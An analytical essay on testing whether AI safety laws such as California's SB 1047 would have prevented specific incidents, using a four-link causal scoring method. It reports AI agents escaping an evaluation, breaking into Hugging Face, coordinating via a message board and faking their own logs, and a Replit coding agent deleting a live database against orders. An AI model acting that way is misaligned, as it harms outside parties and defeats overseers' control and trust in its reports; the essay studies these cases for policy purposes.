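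The analyst should also find out which incidents inspired the law. California is reconsidering its definition of a critical safety incident because of the Hugging Face attack, so the new definition will almost certainly cover that attack. Incidents the drafters did not know about, including later ones, would be a better test.

### How well experts and models agree

MIT sorts the AI Incident Database with language models because scoring a thousand incidents by hand takes a long time. Its June 2026 pilot study tested the models on 10 incidents.

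Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports and independently classified each incident. Their agreement on the AI Act's risk level, from minimal to unacceptable, was 0.56, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. By the usual convention, that is "moderate". Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31.

The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on one label for each incident. These labels were the standard for judging eight models. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the models scored below zero, meaning they agreed with these labels less often than chance would predict.

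MIT asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the reviewers, and suggest clearer instructions. With all five suggestions added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on every classification task.

The improvement is weak evidence, because MIT tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents whose errors had prompted them, so better results were to be expected. With only 10 incidents, changing a single label also moves the rate of exact matches by 10 percentage points. MIT plans to hold back some incidents for a proper check.

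The models also differed in how often they repeated their own answers. Over three runs, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, while Haiku 4.5 was consistent 69% of the time. A consistent model can still be wrong every time, so running one model twice doesn't replace using a second scorer.

These results suggest that preventability scores for AI incidents will need wide ranges. The risk level matters only for the first link, and agreement will probably be lower on the later ones.

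### What AI incident databases leave out

Companies know the most about how their AI systems fail, but they have reasons not to publish what they know. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that records a harm in detail may be creating evidence for someone who later sues it. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies and governments would share records with it, but they have not done so on the scale he wanted. Public databases therefore depend heavily on what journalists, researchers and courts choose to pursue.

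This selection can make a rule look effective when it isn't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports about AI agents. Among the generative AI systems that acted on their own, 8% of the records for agents that needed human approval involved actual harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. A supporter of a human approval law might conclude that approval prevents most harm.

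But the two groups of records came from different kinds of sources. Of the 25 records for agents that needed approval, 23 were researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which rarely involve a victim, while more than half of the records for fully autonomous agents were real attacks or accidents. After Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for this difference, the shares were 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. The adjusted figures still rest on very few real accidents involving approval, so they don't show that approval is useless either.

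Most reports also leave out the information a scorer needs for the third link. In 390 of the 487 records, the source had no information on whether the safeguards had worked. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how well safeguards work, partly because people seldom report the safeguards that do.

Incident databases rarely record how often people used a system without trouble. Suppose a database lists 30 accidents with agents that acted without approval and 3 with agents that needed approval. If the first group ran a million tasks and the second ran 10,000, the accident rate was ten times higher with approval. Someone who had only the accident counts would think the rate was lower with approval.

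The incidents that a rule prevents leave no record. When the railroads met the deadline for positive train control (PTC), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the agency would "silently mark our success with every train crash prevented". Those prevented crashes might eventually show up as a lower accident rate. Measuring a similar fall in AI incidents would require consistent reporting before and after a law takes effect.

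McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software flaws. He also notes that many companies keep records of complaints and bugs without calling them incidents. If companies shared those records, scorers could see more near misses that safeguards caught.

### A scoring sheet for one incident

A scoring sheet should state the harm, the rule and the sources the scorer read, then give a range for each of the four links. One example is the Replit database deletion of July 2025, record AIR-2025-0061 in Kumar and colleagues' registry. The agent reportedly acted during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

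The harm to prevent is the loss of that data. The rule, invented for this example, takes effect on 1 January 2025 and requires any company that supplies an AI coding agent to stop the agent from deleting a live database unless a person approves that deletion. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The ranges below are illustrative judgments, and a real exercise would need a second scorer.

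| Link | Evidence that it holds | Reason for doubt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | The company supplied a coding agent, the database was live, and the rule was six months old | Public accounts may have some details wrong | 0.95 to 1 |
| Someone acts differently | The agent ran several consequential commands without separate approval, so the company would have had to change something | The company might have added the step late or let users switch it off | 0.6 to 0.9 |
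| The changed action breaks the sequence of causes | The user wanted no changes and would probably have refused | The request might not have made clear that data would be lost | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| The harm does not come by another route | The rule covers every way of deleting the database | The agent might have asked again until the user approved | 0.8 to 0.95 |

Multiplying the lowest values gives 27%, and multiplying the highest gives 77%. That range would score between 2 and 4 on the FAA's scale. A review that checked only coverage, as the CSB's did, would have counted the incident as covered.

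The sheet also needs a line for benefits short of prevention. Here, a user who approved the deletion by mistake would still have had a record of the request, which might have helped them discover the loss sooner.

The third link depends mainly on how the agent deleted the data. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident, the software's tests ran on the live database, so an agent could destroy data just by running them. If the logs showed that this had happened, the user might have seen only a request to run tests, so a scorer might lower the third link to between 0.2 and 0.5, for a total of 9% to 43%. If the logs contained a plain command to delete the database, the scorer might raise the link to between 0.85 and 0.95, for a total of 39% to 81%.

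## Testing claims that an AI rule is futile or sufficient

After a thief takes a bicycle from the shed, one resident may call the council's lock rule futile, and another may say it would have been enough to stop him. Both claims come in several forms, and the form determines which of the four links an analyst should check.

| Claim | Link to check |
|---|---|
| "The rule would not have applied" | The rule applies |
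| "They would have ignored it" | Someone acts differently |
| "They would have found another way" | The harm does not come by another route |
| "It targets a different harm" | The rule applies, or the changed action breaks the sequence of causes |
| "This bill would have stopped it" | All four |
| "Existing law already covers it" | Whichever link failed under the existing law |

A rule aimed at one harm can also prevent another. If the council had required locks to keep out squatters, the locks would also have stopped thieves, just as pens meant to limit disease would have kept the sheep in *Gorris v Scott* from being washed overboard. The objection that a rule had a different aim works only if that aim limits the duty or the precaution. A landlord worried about squatters might lock the shed only at night, and a thief might come during the day.

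The claim that existing law already covers an incident is often an argument against a new rule. If the existing law applied and the harm happened anyway, one of that law's other links failed, and the new rule is redundant only if it would have failed too. In the Hugging Face attack, the federal ban on computer break-ins failed at the second link, where a rule about isolating tests might have succeeded.

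### Hirschman on futility

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three types: perversity (the reform will worsen the problem), futility (it will change nothing) and jeopardy (it will endanger something valuable that people already have). His examples of futility include the argument by the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto that a small elite would go on ruling even if everyone could vote.

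Hirschman complained that critics often declared a reform futile before it had time to work or its supporters could correct their mistakes. He also noticed that critics accused the same reform of changing nothing and of making matters worse, which can't both be true.

He found that reformers use a reversed version of each argument. Opponents say a reform is futile because society can't change in that way, while reformers say resistance is futile because history is already on their side. Opponents predict disaster if the reform goes ahead, and reformers predict disaster if it doesn't.

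Both of the reformers' arguments appear in the debate over AI. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) wrote, "Regulation is unquestionably coming for AI," though she warned readers against treating that as the lesson of the Hugging Face attack. The Governor of California (2026) predicted in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* that the risk of catastrophe would grow unless governments strengthened their oversight. Both statements may be true, but neither is evidence that a particular rule would work.

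Someone who supports one AI rule can argue that another would be futile. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has not supported a complete pause in AI development. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download countless open-source models. This is a futility claim about the fourth link, which an analyst could test by checking whether those models can do what OpenAI's prototype did.

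Hirschman did not think such arguments were always false. Reforms do sometimes fail or backfire, so recognising the type of argument is only a reason to ask for evidence.

### The 2024 arguments over SB 1047

The bill's opponents included Google, Meta and OpenAI. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that developers wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the way companies build models. OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, expected developers to avoid building on models that someone else could shut down. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, called the requirements "premature" and said that the bill focused on hypothetical risks. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* also lists Hugging Face as a critic.

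On the other side, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Anthropic, which gave it measured support, expected serious misuse of AI in perhaps one to three years. Wiener told KQED that the bill was about harms people were already trying to cause, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon.

Much of the argument in 2024 was about people misusing AI, but no person ordered the attack at Hugging Face. The bill's text also covered models acting with little human oversight, though someone who judged it only by how its supporters promoted it might conclude that it targeted a different harm.

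In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He wrote that it also ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or used sensitive data, and that it could hold back useful innovation. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

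These reasons include all three of Hirschman's types. They are compatible here, because a law could leave small models unregulated and also make people less careful about them.

The events of 2026 support some of Newsom's reasons better than others. One of the Anthropic models that broke into outside systems was not a frontier model, as he might have predicted. But a law based on where companies deploy AI would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was only testing the prototype and never deployed it.

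### What the final bill required

The start date for audits depends on the version of the bill. In 2024 a committee of the California Assembly considered amendments that would have started audits in 2028, too late for the Hugging Face attack. The bill that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have started them on 1 January 2026.

That text defines "critical harm" by kind and scale. The definition covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covers harm on the same scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The Hugging Face attack arguably involved that kind of conduct but caused far less harm.

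However, the bill's main duties concern the risk of a critical harm, whether or not one has occurred. Most would have applied by July 2026 if Newsom had signed the bill.

| Duty | In force by July 2026? | Did it apply to internal tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut down a model and every copy the developer controls | Yes | Yes |
| Write and follow a safety protocol, including when to shut down | Yes | Yes |
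| Assess the model and add safeguards before using it | Yes | Not to a "reasonable evaluation" |
| Not use a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Not to a "reasonable evaluation" |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |

The exception for reasonable evaluations is a serious gap, because the attack began during an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that a test with weak isolation and no safety filters was not "reasonable", but the bill does not define the word.

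State guidance on preventing critical harms and binding rules on how to conduct audits were not due until 1 January 2027, so in July 2026 auditors might have had only the bill's general instruction to follow best practices.

### The attack and the four links

**The rule applies.** This link probably holds for the protocol, shutdown and audit duties. GPT-5.6 Sol very likely exceeded the bill's computing and cost thresholds. The state could later change the computing threshold, but the original applied until 2027, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether regulators would have changed it by July 2026.

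Whether the reporting duty covered the attack is less certain. A reportable incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm in one of four ways. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe the attack well, and neither requires injury or deception. That supports Wiener's statement to Mission Local that there were several ways for the bill to apply. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not demonstrably make a mass-casualty event more likely.

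**Someone acts differently.** The shutdown duty might have changed little, since OpenAI's staff could apparently have stopped the test on 27 June anyway. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping every copy of a model that the developer controls. OpenAI had already released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and a company would be very unlikely to withdraw a model from its customers because of suspicious activity in one test.

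The protocol might have mattered more, because the bill required senior staff to make sure employees followed it. But OpenAI would have written the protocol itself. The company's 30-minute limit for resolving alerts appears to date from after the attack, so an earlier protocol might not have included a time limit.

SB 1047's fines would have been a stronger incentive than SB 53's. If a violation led to theft or harm to property, the bill allowed a first fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing. A company that thought only about fines would spend $1 million on a precaution if it reduced the chance of a $50 million fine by more than two percentage points.

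To help prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, an audit would have had to finish before the intrusion began on 11 July 2026. The bill required an audit each year from January 2026 but set no month. If OpenAI's first audit was equally likely to finish on any day of 2026, the chance that it finished before the intrusion was about 52%. If OpenAI needed ten weeks to act on the findings, the chance of finishing early enough falls to about 33%.

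The auditor would also have had to look at how OpenAI isolated its tests. The bill's cybersecurity duty mainly covered people gaining access to a model or misusing it, not a model getting out. But the bill counted removing a model's safeguards as a "post-training modification", and the protocol had to describe how the company tested the risks of such modifications. An auditor could therefore have asked what contained a model while its filters were off.

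Reporting would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the problem early. If the 72-hour reporting period had started with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion. But Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, cites a Reuters account that OpenAI staff spotted clues only on 18 and 19 July. If the period had started then, the report would have been due on 21 or 22 July, and OpenAI went public on 21 July anyway.

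**The changed action breaks the sequence of causes.** Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, unless they had already left programs running elsewhere. Better isolation is a less certain remedy because the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in outside software, which an auditor would have been unlikely to find. An auditor might have noticed the shared message board, and Wang and colleagues' replay suggests that removing it would have made it harder for agents to cooperate.

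A rule is sufficient only if the harm would not have happened another way. In the two weeks between the alert and the intrusion, OpenAI could have stopped the test, fixed what seemed to be the cause, and restarted it with the same models pursuing the same goal.

The ranges in the table are illustrative judgments based on this evidence.

| Duty | The rule applies | Someone acts differently in time | The action breaks the sequence | No other route | Chance of prevention |
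|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and shutdown | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 4% to 32% |
| Yearly audit | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2% to 19% |
| Report within 72 hours | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4% to 10% |

If the three duties worked independently, the chance that at least one would have prevented the attack would be between about 7% and 50%. Their effects probably overlap, since a company that follows its protocol carefully is also more likely to act on an audit, so 50% is probably too high. SB 1047 probably would not have prevented the attack, but it had a real chance of doing so.

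Most of the uncertainty is in the second link, and OpenAI has the records that would reduce it. These records include OpenAI's instructions to on-call staff and anything managers wrote after an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. According to Mission Local, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which could obtain them.

### The 2026 positions

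Wiener's belief that SB 1047 would have covered the incident is well supported, because several of the bill's duties would have applied to OpenAI and its reporting duty arguably covered the attack itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that with SB 1047 California "could have started" to set up audits. That cautious wording fits the bill, under which audits would have begun in 2026 and binding audit rules were due a year later. Calvin also claimed that companies would have had to take additional measures against loss of control, but this is true only of measures against critical harm.

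Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Lofgren's description of the risks as hypothetical looks weaker after the attack, at least for loss of control. Her objection that the science was underdeveloped is harder to dismiss, because auditors in early 2026 would have had no agreed standard for isolating a test of hacking agents.

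Khanna argued for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. He called reinforcement learning "the exact issue that caused" the incident. This is plausible, since a model trained that way might learn to pursue a test score by any available means. But the outside investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training, so the public evidence does not establish it. His proposal also has no text, start date or penalty, so nobody can yet test it against the four links. A federal law might have worked better than SB 1047, but no comprehensive federal AI law existed in 2026, so it isn't a realistic baseline.

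Klonick argued that hype about the attack was leading lawmakers to the wrong remedy. OpenAI had stressed how capable and determined its models were, which made them seem too powerful to control and a kill switch seem like the obvious solution. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thought the attack instead showed that an ordinary company had switched off its own safeguards and contained its test badly. She recommended audits of containment, incident reporting, liability to outsiders and security standards for internal tests.

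Her criticism of kill switches fits the evidence from 27 June, when OpenAI had the means to stop the test but had not decided to. It applies less well to SB 1047, which combined a shutdown duty with audits and reporting. She also wrote that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That understates what they did, since they found a previously unknown flaw and, as METR later reported, faked some of their own logs.

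Newsom has since moved towards the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations on a kill switch, outside safety evaluators and wider incident reporting (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations he published on 18 November include independent testing at every stage of training and development, which would close the gap that SB 1047 left for evaluations. They also propose letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power would not have helped Hugging Face unless the state had known about the agents before 11 July, so it depends on faster reporting. Newsom's change of mind is not evidence that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because he already knew what had happened.

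### Mistakes on both sides

People can easily mistake a claim that a rule would have covered an incident for a claim that it would have prevented it. Wiener claimed only that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he also told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Someone who hears the two remarks together may think the attack shows that his bill would have worked. The attack supports his warning that the risk was real, but it doesn't show whether the bill would have reduced that risk. By the estimates above, the protocol duty was at least 90% likely to apply and at most 32% likely to prevent the attack.

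Critics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a rule as useless because it might fail. Newsom was right that SB 1047 left out small models, but that shows only that its protection was incomplete. Suppose small models cause 40% of incidents and the bill would prevent 30% of the rest. It would then prevent 18% of all incidents. Newsom also worried that the bill would create a false sense of security. In this example, the bill would increase total incidents only if that false confidence raised the number of incidents with small models by more than 45% (18 ÷ 40), which is possible but would need evidence.

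Both sides also generalise from one incident to a whole class. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, compared the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted, and thought the implications went well beyond one model or company. Later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his view of how models behave, but a remedy for one case may not work for others that look similar. An instruction to pause a test after an alert might have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have helped the Replit customer whose coding agent deleted a live database, because the agent was not being tested.

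A famous incident is also weak evidence of how common such incidents are. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test logs. If a law required people to read every log, they would read about 47,000 for each break-in they found, so lawmakers would do better to require automated searches.

People can also judge a rule only by the incident that started the argument and ignore its effect on later ones. Suppose a reporting rule has a 5% chance of preventing the first attack and a 20% chance of preventing each of the next five. On average, it would prevent 1.05 of the six attacks, but a critic who looked only at the first would count 0.05.

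A reporting rule can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or of facts that gave it good reason to believe one had happened. A company that monitored its tests less would therefore have had fewer incidents to report. An analyst who credits a reporting rule with warnings about future incidents should also subtract any warnings lost because companies stopped looking.

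### Prevention and whether a rule is worth having

A ban on testing AI models' hacking abilities would have been more likely to prevent the Hugging Face attack than any duty in SB 1047. But it would also have kept developers from finding out before release how dangerous their models were, and they might have first found out when a criminal used one in an attack.

Even a less drastic rule can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose attacks like this one happen twice a year and cost $10 million each, and a rule costing $50 million a year would prevent half of them. The rule would save $10 million a year, so these attacks alone would not justify it. Some rules are also hard to undo. Klonick cites cookie notices on websites, which people know are relatively ineffective but which survive because it is hard to build enough political support to replace them.

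A rule that would have done nothing for Hugging Face could still be worth having. SB 1047's main purpose was to prevent much larger harms. If a rule reduced the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, it would save an expected $100 million a year, twice the cost in the last example. Nobody could confirm such a small reduction from past incidents, so the case for the rule would depend on judgment about how catastrophes might happen.

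A rule can also help victims after an attack. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it suspected a leading AI company but did not know which one. A duty on OpenAI to search its logs promptly after such an announcement, and to tell the victim what it found, would not have prevented the break-in, but Hugging Face might have learned sooner which systems to check and whom to ask for compensation.

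Lawmakers have to decide before the evidence is complete. In their analysis of SB 53, California Assembly staff (2025) wrote that early rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI's abilities suddenly improve. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote his state's first AI safety bill, argued for acting early, telling Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack". His argument is strongest for rules that are easy to correct, such as a reporting duty with a deadline that regulators can change, and weaker for a ban that might stop research for years.
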